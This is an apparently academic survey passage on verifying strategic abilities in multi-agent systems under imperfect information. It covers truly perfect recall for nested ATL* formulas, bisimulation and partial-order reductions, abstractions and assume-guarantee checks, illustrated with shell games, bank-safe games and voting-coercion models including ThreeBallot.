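The times for the bounds exclude building the model, which took 14 seconds for four voters and 44 minutes for the largest bridge model. Although MCMAS was slow on other checks, it took only 0.12 seconds with four voters to reject the false claim that a voter can finish unpunished without voting for candidate 1. The bounds save the most time when a winning strategy exists and the exact method has to find it.

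The bounds agreed perfectly in ordinary bridge partly because the decks were small. Jamroga and colleagues worked through selected deals from the bridge literature by hand and found that the gap widens for decks of more than 20 cards. The models also suit the method because the declarer keeps track of which cards have been played. The absent-minded variant is a fairer test, and it shows what the steadfast step contributes. With the ordinary next step, the bounds agreed in only 0%, 5% and 30% of deals for the three sizes. The answer in all of those deals was "no", because the weaker lower bound never established that a winning strategy existed.

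Jamroga and colleagues (2019) store the information sets in a data structure that reduces running time and memory use, and they combine the bounds on formulas with simplified models.

*Approximate Verification of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information Using Local Models* (Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Kim, 2025) computes the lower bound for single agents with much less computation. The fixpoint mostly adds or removes whole information sets, so it can run on a small model whose states are the agent's local states. An event takes the agent from one local state to another if, somewhere in the full model, the other agents can act unnoticed for a while and the event then occurs. If the formula is true in this local model, the agent has the ability in the full model.

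The test property was that a voter can vote for candidate 1 without giving the coercer proof. On the full model, checking the lower bound took 2,659 seconds for five voters and exceeded the two-hour limit for six. On the local model, it took less than a hundredth of a second for up to eight voters, because a voter's local model does not grow with the number of other voters.

Building the local model takes most of the time. For six voters it took 29 seconds, compared with 1,206 seconds for the full model, but for eight it took over an hour. When voters could vote again, it took about 19 seconds for any number of voters from two to nine, because of an optimisation that relies on the voters interacting only with the coercer. The method handles single agents, goals that the agent can observe, and formulas without nested abilities. It provides only a lower bound, so it can show that a voter is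 able to do something but not that an attacker is unable to.

Exact checking is undecidable for teams with perfect recall, so other researchers accept "undefined" as a third answer. Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Malvone (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Method for Verifying Strategic Properties in Multi-Agent Systems*, replace the game with a full-information abstraction. Any definite answer for the abstraction also holds for the original game. If the answer is undefined, they refine the abstraction and try again. *A Three-valued Approach to Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* also approximates hidden information with full information, and searches for the states that make the answer undefined so that refinement can start there. *Towards the Verification of Strategic Properties in Multi-Agent Systems with Imperfect Information* instead looks for parts of the model where part of the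 formula is decidable, and builds a verification result from them.

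## Handling memory when one ability is nested inside another

In the last of the three shooting galleries, the man lost his subjective ability to hit the duck as soon as the cells closed, even with perfect recall. When one ability operator is inside the goal of another, the usual definition evaluates the inner one as if the agent had no memory of what happened before. Many practical requirements nest abilities like this, and the lost memory can change whether they hold.

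### Abilities that concern other abilities

A nested formula describes what a coalition can make possible or impossible for somebody. Bulling and colleagues give the example of a football robot that should pass the ball so that its teammate is then able to score, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F(ball_b ∧ ⟨⟨b⟩⟩F goal). Policies often take this form because they are meant to give people options and let them choose. Bulling and colleagues also describe an education ministry that should ensure that every student who could conceivably get into university has a way of getting in. Security requirements usually negate the inner operator, since the aim is to keep an attacker from being able to do something.

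Their main security example is coercion in voting. It is the earlier voting model with one voter v and two candidates: the voter may give the coercer c proof of the vote, and c then decides whether to punish. Without proof, c cannot tell the votes apart. This formula expresses that the voter can prevent coercion:

⟨⟨v⟩⟩G ¬⟨⟨c⟩⟩G (end → (pun ↔ ¬voted1))

The part from ⟨⟨c⟩⟩ onwards means that the coercer can ensure that the voter is punished if and only if they did not vote for candidate 1. The whole formula means that the voter can prevent the coercer from ever having that ability.

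On the subjective reading, the formula is true at the start. The voter only has to refuse to hand over proof, because the coercer must then treat both votes alike and gets one wrong. On the objective reading, the formula is false, because after a vote for candidate 1 the uniform strategy "do not punish" gives the coercer the desired result, and after a vote for candidate 2 the uniform strategy "punish" does. The same would happen with a perfectly secret ballot, so every voting system in which someone can punish voters afterwards would fail the objective version.

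In the bank safe example, a verifier could avoid this problem by starting before the banker chose a code. That does not help here, because under the G operator the coercer's ability must also be checked in every later state. The requirement has to be stated with the subjective reading, which is the one that forgetting affects.

### The shell game

Bulling and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a simplified shell game. A shuffler s puts a ball in the left or the right shell while the guesser g watches. The shuffler then turns the shells over without moving them around, and the guesser picks one and wins if it contains the ball. The only two states the guesser cannot tell apart are those in which the shells are closed and nobody has picked yet.

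At the start, ⟨⟨g⟩⟩F win is true on the subjective reading with perfect recall. The guesser picks the shell in which the ball was visible. This strategy is uniform because the two histories differ in a state that the guesser can recognise.

The formula ⟨⟨s⟩⟩F ¬⟨⟨g⟩⟩F win means that the shuffler can eventually make the guesser unable to win. When the shells are closed and the ball is on the left, the standard definition requires the guesser to have a single strategy that wins both from this state and from the state with the ball on the right. No such strategy exists, so the guesser counts as unable to win. Every course of play passes through one of these two closed states, so the formula is true at the start.

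Under the standard definition, then, the guesser can win against anything the shuffler does, yet the shuffler can take that ability away however the guesser plays. The shuffler needs no plan to do this, because ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F ¬⟨⟨g⟩⟩F win is also true.

The definition works this way because ATL* extends an older logic of branching time, whose designers assumed that a program's future behaviour depends only on its current state. Under that assumption, the truth of a formula also depends only on the state, so an algorithm can work out inner abilities first and replace them with labels. But the knowledge of an agent with perfect recall also depends on how play reached the state. In *ATL∗ With Truly Perfect Recall*, Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici compare the definition's effect to nested quantifiers in first-order logic, where an inner "there is an x" overrides the value that an outer one gave to x.

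### Evaluating formulas on histories

The repaired semantics, which Bulling and colleagues call truly perfect recall, evaluates formulas at histories instead of states. Let h be the history so far, and let h ≈A h′ mean that at least one member of A cannot tell h and h′ apart. A basic fact holds at h if it holds in the last state of h. The rule for abilities is:

- M, h ⊨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ if and only if there is a uniform perfect-recall strategy s for A such that, for every h′ with h ≈A h′ and every continuation of h′ on which A follows s, γ is true from the last state of h′ onwards.

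In the objective version, h′ can only be h itself. The past determines which histories the coalition has to consider and what its strategy may depend on. It does not count towards the goal, so F p is not true merely because p held earlier. At the start of play, h is a single state, so the repair makes no difference to formulas without nested abilities.

In the shell game with the ball on the left, the guesser's history is "no ball yet, ball on the left, shells closed". The guesser can distinguish this history from the one with the ball on the right, so only this history has to be considered, and "pick left" wins. The table shows whether the guesser can win at each point.

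| Point in the game | Standard, subjective | Repaired, subjective | Objective, standard or repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| no ball yet | yes | yes | yes |
| ball visible on the left | yes | yes | yes |
| shells closed, ball on the left | no | yes | yes |

If the guesser goes on to pick correctly, then at every point in that play the guesser is able to win. So ⟨⟨s⟩⟩F ¬⟨⟨g⟩⟩F win is false under the repaired definition, as it should be. The objective "yes" in the last row doesn't depend on memory, since a blindfolded guesser would get it too.

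In security analysis, forgetting can make an unsafe system look safe. Suppose a voting machine displays two slips, one after the other, each black or white. The slips have the same colour after a vote for candidate 1 and different colours after a vote for candidate 2, so one slip alone reveals nothing about the vote. The environment picks the colour of the first slip and decides, for each slip, whether the coercer sees it. The coercer must decide whether to punish the voter while the second slip is displayed.

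Under the standard definition, the voter's formula is true for this machine. Before the second slip appears, the coercer cannot be sure of seeing it, and once it appears, the definition disregards the first slip. Under the repaired definition, the formula is false, because a coercer who has seen both slips knows the vote, and the voter cannot prevent this.

The repair only restores what each agent saw. *Knowledge Sharing in Coalitions* (Jiang, Zhang and Perrussel, 2015) describes a shell game with two guessers. One sees the ball but cannot pick a shell, and the other picks without having seen the ball. Like the robber and the bribed clerk, they can win only if they share what they know, however good their memories are.

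### Why objective ability needs no repair

Bulling and colleagues prove that the standard and repaired definitions of objective ability agree on every ATL* formula. They find this surprising because the repair also changes which strategies are uniform, as an agent that remembers more can act differently in more situations.

Their proof unfolds the model M into a tree that has one node for every history from the starting state q. A node has the labels and available actions of the last state of its history, and an agent confuses two nodes if it confuses the two histories. The proof then has three steps:

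1. M and the tree satisfy the same objective formulas under the standard definition, as Bulling and Jamroga had shown.
2. In the tree, the standard and repaired definitions agree, because each node already contains its whole past and there is nothing left to forget.
3. The tree and M satisfy the same formulas under the repaired definition, which evaluates M on histories anyway.

When an inner ability is evaluated after a history h, the strategy starts from the last state of h in M and from the node h in the tree. In both models, the objective test covers only continuations of h itself. These continuations all begin with h, so an agent can tell two of them apart in the tree exactly when it can tell apart the parts that follow h. A plan that works in one model therefore works in the other.

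On the subjective reading, the first step fails. Bulling and Jamroga show this with the gallery in which the man can look into the cells and then return to his firing position. The obvious way to make the formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X⟨⟨a⟩⟩X⟨⟨a⟩⟩X shot true is to look, return and shoot. Under the standard definition, the formula is false in the original model because, once the man is back at his firing position, the third operator requires his strategy to work also from the state with the duck in the other cell. The formula is true in the tree because the node records what he saw.

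Making the man confuse this node with the corresponding one for the other cell would not fix the tree. He can tell the two nodes' histories apart, so the tree would no longer represent his memory correctly. Bulling and Jamroga instead add new trees at every node where an inner ability might need evaluating, one for each state that looks like the current one. The agent cannot tell the roots of these trees from the node. The extra trees serve only to reproduce the forgetting. Bulling and Jamroga call the result a pando, after a grove of aspens that share one root system.

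Bulling and Jamroga wrote in the same paper that ATL* is not expressive enough to distinguish the two kinds of recall. The shell game is a counterexample for subjective ability. Its formula mentions only single agents, for whom mutual, common and distributed knowledge coincide, so the counterexample holds whichever kind of group knowledge one chooses.

### Differences in expressive power and cost

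Bulling and colleagues prove that each of the two subjective logics can distinguish games that the other cannot. Their expressive powers are therefore incomparable, and there is no general translation between them.

The example for one direction has two corridors that look different, each leading to a room with a red and a green button. Red wins in the left room and green wins in the right one. A player starts in the left corridor. The rooms look different in one version of the game and the same in the other. Under the standard definition, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X⟨⟨a⟩⟩X win is true in the first version and false in the second. Under the repaired definition, every formula has the same value in both versions, because the player remembers the corridor.

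The other direction is harder to show. If the rooms look the same, the nested formula under the repaired definition distinguishes a version in which the corridors look different from one in which they look the same too, but the plain formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F win already does so under both definitions. Bulling and colleagues therefore use a game in which a second player's extra moves prevent any formula from distinguishing the two versions under the standard definition, while ⟨⟨1⟩⟩X⟨⟨2⟩⟩X win still distinguishes them under the repaired one.

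The repair also makes model checking harder for subjective ability. Model checking for coalitions with perfect recall remains undecidable, as Dima and Ţiplea proved, so the comparison covers only formulas whose operators each name at most one agent. For these, model checking is EXPTIME-complete under the standard definition, and it stays so for objective ability after the repair. Under the repaired subjective definition, formulas with up to k nested layers need k-fold exponential time, and no fixed number of exponentials is enough for all formulas. The voter's formula has two layers, so it is in the class that needs doubly exponential time.

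Nesting requires extra computation because an inner ability no longer depends on the state alone. Each layer of nesting therefore needs its own round of tracking what the agent considers possible, and each round can make the model exponentially larger.

Bulling and colleagues note that a verifier can stay within EXPTIME by using the standard definition or switching to objective ability, but they consider it more important to check the right property. Neither option works for coercion, because even a secret ballot fails under the objective reading, and the machine with the two slips passes under the standard definition.

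### Agents that forget their own actions

Bulling and colleagues point out a gap in their own repair. Their histories list states but not actions, so an agent can forget what it did. In their example, a single player chooses α or β and then waits for one step. The two waiting states look the same to the player, but α leads to a win and β to a loss. At the start, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F win is true because the player can choose α. But ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X⟨⟨a⟩⟩X win is false even under the repaired definition, because the waiting player does not remember which action it chose.

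Leaving out an agent's own actions does no harm without nesting, because an agent that follows one strategy from the start can work out its earlier actions from that strategy and its observations. Bouyer (2017), in *Games on graphs with a public signal monitoring*, notes that the omission makes no difference when strategies start with the game, but does matter for more complex interactions. An inner ability operator is such a case because it discards the outer strategy, which was the agent's only record of what it had done.

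The gap also undermines one of Bulling and colleagues' proofs. They show correctly that every law of the standard subjective reading is also a law of the repaired one. They then give "if a can keep p true forever, then a can still do so in at least one possible next state" as an example of a law that holds only after the repair, but their game with α and β is a counterexample. Let p mean that the player has not lost. The player can keep p true by choosing α, but does not have this ability in either waiting state, because the player cannot tell the two states apart.

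Their conclusion still holds, because a different law can replace the faulty one: if a knows that p will hold in the next state whatever anyone does, then a will know in the next state that p holds. This law is valid after the repair, but under the standard definition it fails in the gallery whose cells close.

Under the definitions of Jiang and colleagues and of Belardinelli and colleagues (2020), two histories are indistinguishable only if the agent also took the same action at every step. This lets Jiang and colleagues prove that an agent who can ensure φ in the next step can also ensure that it will know φ in the next step. Bulling and colleagues say that any semantics for perfect recall should have this property, but theirs has it only if the modeller stores the agent's last action in the state.

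Committing agents to their strategies does not replace memory either. In a variant by Bulling and colleagues, the shuffler may swap the shells at the last moment. If the shuffler has committed to never swapping, the guesser can win from the start. But once the shells are closed, the guesser still cannot win under the standard definition, because the guesser has forgotten where the ball was.

### A check for nested specifications

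A modeller can test whether forgetting affects a specification by comparing what an agent would remember with what the model lets it see:

1. List the ability and knowledge operators inside the goal of another ability. Knowledge operators count because they are a special case of subjective ability. If the list is empty or contains only objective abilities, the standard definition gives the right answer.
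2. For each agent in the list, track the states it would consider possible if it remembered everything. Begin with the states that look like the initial one. After each round, keep the states that can follow from the previous set, given the agent's own action, and that match what the agent now sees.
3. Compare each of these sets with the agent's information set at that point. If a set is smaller, the model makes the agent forget something.
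4. Add the missing observation or action to the state as a variable that the agent can see, and repeat the test.

The tracking always ends because a finite model has only finitely many such sets. If all the sets match and every listed operator names a single agent, the standard answer is correct.

The bank-safe game passes because each of the robber's sets, {q0}, then {q1, q2}, then {*open*} or {*jail*}, is a complete information set. The shell game fails when the shells close, because the guesser's set contains one state and the information set contains two. Letting the guesser tell the two closed states apart repairs the model. For the voting machine, the modeller has to record whether the coercer saw the first slip and, if so, its colour.

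For teams, matching sets are not a guarantee, because the subjective test combines histories that different members confuse. In a game of limited length, the modeller can store each member's full record of observations and actions. In longer games, the modeller can only give agents bounded recall, as Belardinelli and colleagues suggest in their paper on the ThreeBallot voting protocol. Agents can still forget anything older than the bound.

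There is also a quick test for forgetting that needs only a model checker with subjective semantics. It checks two formulas at the start, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p and ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p, where p is a fact that stays true once it becomes true. An agent that remembers its observations and actions keeps its ability for as long as it follows a winning plan, so if both formulas are true, the agent has forgotten something.

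## Shrinking the model without changing the answer

Models of real systems are often too large for a checker, and recording what agents should remember makes them larger still. Verifiers therefore often check a smaller model and apply the answer to the original. Whether this is valid can depend on which reading of ability is used, objective or subjective.

### What the smaller model has to preserve

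On the objective reading, the coalition needs equally good uniform strategies from the actual state in both models. The labels along the outcome paths have to match wherever a difference would affect whether the goal is met. What the members can see during play also matters because it determines which strategies are uniform. If a smaller version of the bank-safe game let the robber tell q1 from q2, he could open the safe from q0 on either reading.

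The subjective reading also requires the smaller model to keep the look-alikes of the starting state, or stand-ins with the same outcomes. Take the small voting model in which a signal can flip the vote. Once the voter has finished, four states look the same to the official who publishes or blocks the result:

| Vote cast | Signal sent | Publishing elects |
|---|---|---|
| candidate 1 | no | candidate 1 |
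| candidate 2 | yes | candidate 1 |
| candidate 2 | no | candidate 2 |
| candidate 1 | yes | candidate 2 |

Suppose the first row describes the actual state, and a verifier deletes every state that can't be reached from it, which removes the other three rows. The official can still make candidate 1 win by publishing, so the objective answer remains "yes". The subjective answer changes from "no" to "yes", because no state is left in which publishing makes candidate 2 win.

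Belardinelli and colleagues safely reduce the same model from nine states to six. They merge the first two rows, merge the last two, and merge the two states in which the voter has voted but not yet decided about the signal. The official still cannot tell a state where publishing elects candidate 1 from one where it elects candidate 2, so both answers stay the same.

### Bisimulation, condition by condition

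A bisimulation is a relation between the states of two models that guarantees such agreement. Belardinelli and colleagues define one for memoryless strategies and a single coalition A. Their definition uses the blocks of the common-knowledge reading. Two states are in the same block if a chain of states connects them in which each state looks the same as the next to some member of A.

Let R relate states of a model M to states of a model M′. R is a simulation if the following holds whenever q R q′:

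1. **Labels.** q and q′ have the same labels.
2. **Look-alikes.** If a member of A confuses q′ with a state r′, then that member also confuses q with some state r such that r R r′.
3. **Moves.** Every uniform plan σ for the block of q has a counterpart σ′ for the block of q′. For any related states r and r′ in these blocks, every state that can follow r′ under σ′ is related to some state that can follow r under σ.
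4. **Blocks.** If q₁ and q₂ are both related to q′, they are in the same block.

R is a bisimulation if it meets these conditions in both directions.

Condition 3 makes σ′ at least as good as σ, since every course of play under σ′ matches one under σ. The counterpart has to be the same for the whole block because uniformity links the members' choices in different states. Condition 2 supplies the starting states for the subjective test and helps keep the translated strategy uniform. The careless reduction of the voting model violates Condition 2 because, in the full model, the official cannot tell the actual state from one where publishing elects candidate 2, and the reduced model has no state corresponding to that one.

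Condition 4 corrects a mistake in an earlier version of the definition. Belardinelli and colleagues give an example with two models. In the first, an agent can reach its goal only by choosing *a* on its first visit to an information set and *b* on its second, which a memoryless agent cannot do. In the second, the two visits take place in different information sets, so a memoryless agent can make both choices and reach the goal. The relation between the models satisfies the first three conditions, but Condition 4 rules it out.

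If q and q′ are bisimilar for A, they satisfy the same ATL* formulas on both readings, provided the formulas mention no coalition other than A. The six-state voting model therefore works for questions about the official but not about the voter, who can distinguish states that the official cannot.

Bisimulation is stricter than the objective reading requires. Deleting q2 from the bank safe model leaves the robber's objective abilities at q1 unchanged, because one digit still opens the safe and the other still sends him to jail. But the deletion changes the subjective answer, which a bisimulation would have to preserve, so no bisimulation can relate the two starting states. Belardinelli and colleagues use a model with this structure to show that two models can satisfy the same objective formulas without being bisimilar. Failing to find a bisimulation therefore does not show that the reduction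 is wrong.

Someone usually has to propose the smaller model and the relation by hand. For a single agent, a program can then check the relation quickly, because each block is one information set and a plan for it is one action. A team, however, may have exponentially many plans for a block. Kurpiewski and colleagues, whose tool STV includes such a check, say that the check takes polynomial time. Belardinelli and colleagues give a much weaker general bound, which places the check in a class that allows four alternating layers of "for all" and "there is". Deciding whether any suitable relation exists adds a fifth layer.

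### The ThreeBallot voting protocol

ThreeBallot, which Ronald Rivest proposed in 2006, is meant to let voters verify an election without cryptography. A ballot consists of three ribbons, each with a bubble for every candidate. The voter marks two of the three bubbles for the chosen candidate and one for every other candidate, separates the ribbons and casts them all. The voter takes home a copy of one ribbon and can later check that it is among the ribbons the officials publish. A candidate's vote count is the number of marks for that candidate minus the number of voters. If three out of five voters choose a candidate, that candidate gets 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 marks, and 8 − 5 = 3 votes.

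Belardinelli and colleagues asked whether an attacker, who is also one of the voters, has a strategy for learning how another voter voted once the ribbons are public. They built three models:

- The full model contains every order of each voter's ribbons. The environment copies the ribbons one by one to random places on a public board.
- The sorted model keeps only one order of each voter's ribbons.
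- The counter model also replaces the board with one running total of marks per candidate.

The table gives the number of states and the time that the model checker MCMAS needed for elections with two candidates.

| Voters | Full model | Sorted model | Counter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 billion, 25 s | 310 million, 10 s | 93,000, 0.5 s |
| 4 | 170 trillion, 1,292 s | 390 billion, 298 s | 7.8 million, 1.3 s |

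With counters, MCMAS could handle nine voters in 140 seconds. The times for the full and sorted models are not fully comparable, because the mode for uniform strategies crashed on those models at these sizes and they had to be run in the mode for full information. That mode still gave a negative answer, which carries over to hidden information.

Reducing the number of states sometimes increased the running time. With two voters and three candidates, sorting reduced the number of states from 330 million to 11 million but increased the time from 13 to 29 seconds. MCMAS stores sets of states as decision diagrams, which can grow when the states become fewer but less regular.

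The study is better evidence for the speed of reduced models than for the security of ThreeBallot. Its models leave out the copy that voters take home, and the attacker can only vote or wait. The published formula also mistakenly uses an arrow from "the ribbons are public and the voter has voted" to "the attacker knows the vote", which makes it true at the start, before anyone has voted. The reported "false" must therefore belong to a different formula. Replacing the arrow with "and" expresses the intended property, but the formula is then trivially false because the environment can keep the poll open forever.

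The step from the sorted model to the counter model also has a gap. In the sorted model, the attacker watches the board fill up, while in the counter model the attacker sees the totals only after publication. Suppose there are two voters, the attacker has not voted, and all of the other voter's ribbons are on the board, but the environment has not yet declared the result public. The attacker can already work out that voter's vote in the sorted model but not in the counter model, so the relation violates condition 2. The property concerns only what the attacker knows after publication, so it may well have the same truth value in both models, but this needs a separate argument.

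### Perfect recall and the common-knowledge reading

For agents with perfect recall, Belardinelli and colleagues relate histories instead of states in their paper on the Hennessy–Milner theorem. The conditions on labels, look-alikes and moves carry over. Condition 4 is no longer needed because an agent with perfect recall can tell its first visit to a place from its second. Bisimilar histories satisfy the same formulas about coalition A under the objective, subjective and common-knowledge readings.

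A Hennessy–Milner theorem states the converse, that models satisfying the same formulas are bisimilar. Belardinelli and colleagues prove it for the common-knowledge reading and show that it fails for the other two. Their counterexample has two agents and two models, each with four states that form a chain of look-alikes. In one model, a single pair of actions wins in all four states. In the other, no uniform joint plan wins in all four, although for each state some plan wins there and in its immediate look-alikes. The subjective test covers only a state and its immediate look-alikes, so it gives the same answers in both models. The common-knowledge test covers the whole chain, so it distinguishes the models.

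The proof turns the search for a bisimulation into a game. One side, Spoiler, tries to expose a difference between the models, and the other, Duplicator, tries to match every move. Each side is a team of two players. One proposes plans and sees only which blocks the game is in, so the plans have to be uniform. The other sees the exact histories and matches them. One of the teams always has a winning strategy. If it is Spoiler, that strategy yields a formula true in one model and false in the other.

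Under the common-knowledge reading, if two models are not bisimilar, some formula is true in one and false in the other. That formula may need an operator for "in the previous state", which ordinary ATL lacks. Belardinelli and colleagues believe the operator might be unnecessary in ATL*.

No algorithm can decide in general whether two finite models have a history-based bisimulation. To prove this, Belardinelli and colleagues adapt Dima and Ţiplea's Turing-machine game and compare it with a simple game in which the agents have exactly one strategy for avoiding an error. The two games are bisimilar if and only if the machine never halts. A verifier can still prove by hand that a particular reduction is correct.

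### Partial-order reduction

In many systems, agents act one at a time and the order of their actions often doesn't matter. If ten voters each take one private step, the model needs 1,024 states to represent who has already moved, and the steps can occur in 3,628,800 orders. A single order passes through only 11 states. Partial-order reduction explores only some of the orders of independent events, those whose order does not affect the resulting state. Kurpiewski and colleagues include it in STV, where it is fully automatic, unlike the search for a bisimulation.

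The reduction must not remove an ordering of events that matters to the goal or the coalition. STV's algorithm therefore takes the coalition and the relevant labels as inputs. An event is visible if it changes one of these labels or involves a member of the coalition. For every path in the full model, the reduced model should contain a path with the same visible events in the same order.

Under this condition, one can derive soundness for the objective reading in four steps:

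1. Suppose a uniform memoryless strategy fails in the full model, so that one of its outcome paths violates the goal.
2. The reduced model contains a path with the same visible events in the same order.
3. The members of the coalition pass through the same local states on this path, so the strategy prescribes the same actions and the path is one of its outcomes.
4. The labels change in the same order, so the path also violates the goal and the strategy fails in the reduced model.

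Conversely, every outcome path in the reduced model is also one in the full model, so a strategy that fails in the reduced model fails in the full one. The argument assumes that the goal contains no X, because the two paths may take a different number of steps between visible events. It also requires that each agent's choices depend only on its own local state. An agent who saw the whole state could react to the order of other agents' private steps, so step 3 would no longer hold.

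STV uses the subjective reading, which requires one more step. Take a look-alike of the initial state that the reduction has dropped, and a path from it on which the strategy fails. If the look-alike is reachable from the initial state, we can prepend the route to it and find the matching path in the reduced model. Cutting that path after as many visible events as the route contains gives a state that looks the same to every member of the coalition and from which the strategy also fails. The reduction is therefore sound for the subjective reading too, as long as only reachable look-alikes count. If unreachable ones also count, the argument does not apply, because there is no route to prepend.

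### Abstractions with a third answer

A more radical approach merges states that behave differently, so the smaller model may not always give an answer. *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues, 2020) provides a general framework for this. Besides "true" and "false", its formulas can take values such as "undecided" or degrees of evidence, for example that an area is polluted.

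One application uses two kinds of transitions. A "may" transition is possible but need not be available in every state the abstraction has merged, while a "must" transition is available in all of them. A claim about all next states is true if it holds after every "may" transition, false if it fails after some "must" transition, and otherwise undecided.

Suppose a verifier merges q1 and q2 of the bank-safe game into one state, "the code is set". Typing 0 may then open the safe or send the robber to jail, and so may typing 1, so whether the robber can open the safe is undecided. This result is compatible with both the objective "yes" and the subjective "no" at q1, and the verifier has to split the merged state to find out more.

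The framework covers objective ability. It gives each strategy the worst value that the goal takes on any of its outcome paths, and it gives the ability the value of the best strategy. If the values have no single ranking, the ability gets a combination of the strategies' values instead. For the subjective reading, Jamroga and colleagues add the paths from the look-alike states but leave the full treatment for later work. The computation needed for checking grows only linearly with the number of extra truth values.

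Other abstractions cover neither objective nor subjective ability. *Practical Abstraction for Model Checking of Multi-Agent Systems* (Jamroga and Kim, 2023) removes variables from the description of a system, so the model checker never has to build the full model. The paper proves the method correct for temporal formulas about all paths. A "true" result carries over to the original system if the abstraction allows all of the original's behaviour, and a "false" result carries over if the abstraction allows nothing beyond that behaviour.

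Such a formula does not state that a strategy exists, and removing a variable that an agent can see changes which strategies are uniform. The method could still help check one given strategy. Once the coalition's actions are fixed, the strategy succeeds if the goal holds on all remaining paths. A result of "true" that carries over to the original model proves objective ability if the actual state is the only initial state, and subjective ability if all its look-alikes are initial states.

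### Checking agents one at a time

Assume-guarantee verification avoids building the full model by examining each member of a coalition separately. Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2022), in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability*, replace the rest of the system with an assumption, a simplified environment that allows at least everything the member's actual neighbours can do. Their rule has two premises:

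- Each member i can enforce its own goal ψᵢ when it faces only its assumption.
- Each assumption covers the real behaviour of the agents around that member.

The coalition can therefore enforce all the goals ψᵢ together in the full system, because a strategy that works in a freer environment also works in the real one, and each member can follow its own strategy regardless of what the others do.

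Mikulski and colleagues tested the rule on a voting model in which a coercer may punish voters. The formula states that the first voter can avoid punishment unless they vote for candidate 1. In the assumption, the coercer waits only for this voter's report and ignores what the other voters do.

| Voters | States, full model | States, voter with assumption | Time, full model | Time, voter with assumption |
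|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 279,000 | 7,889 | 30 s | 0.5 s |
| 5 | 6.4 million | 55,200 | over 2 h | 8 s |
| 6 | over 2 h to build | 386,000 | – | 135 s |

The times are for fixpoint approximation, which gave a conclusive "yes" wherever it finished. A direct search for a strategy took less than a tenth of a second in all three reduced models. With seven voters, even the reduced model took more than two hours.

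The rule covers objective ability at the initial state, because a strategy has to succeed only on paths that start there. It does not cover X or nested abilities. If a premise fails, the question remains open, because the assumption may be too permissive or the members may be able to succeed only together. For example, two robots can bring their carriage to position 1 together, but neither can do it alone, so the rule cannot establish their joint ability by giving each robot this goal.

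### Checking whether a reduction fits the claim

A reader can judge a reported reduction by going through these points:

1. **Truth condition.** Look at the starting states in the soundness theorem, not just in the tool's description. A theorem about time and knowledge alone is not enough: Belardinelli and colleagues show two models that are bisimilar in that sense but differ in what an agent can achieve.
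2. **Look-alikes.** For a subjective claim, check that the look-alikes of the start survived, and whether unreachable ones count. If the method preserves only objective ability and the goal has no nested abilities, add a fresh start that leads to all the look-alikes before reducing the model.
3. **Coalition.** A reduction for one coalition may merge states that another coalition can tell apart. Each coalition in the formula needs its own justification.
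4. **Goal.** Every label in the formula has to survive. Check also whether the theorem allows X and nested abilities.
5. **Memory.** A proof for memoryless strategies does not automatically cover perfect recall. A variable that records past observations can look redundant to someone simplifying the model, but removing it may take away an ability.
6. **Direction.** A bisimulation transfers both "yes" and "no". A successful assume-guarantee proof transfers only "yes", and a failed one transfers nothing.
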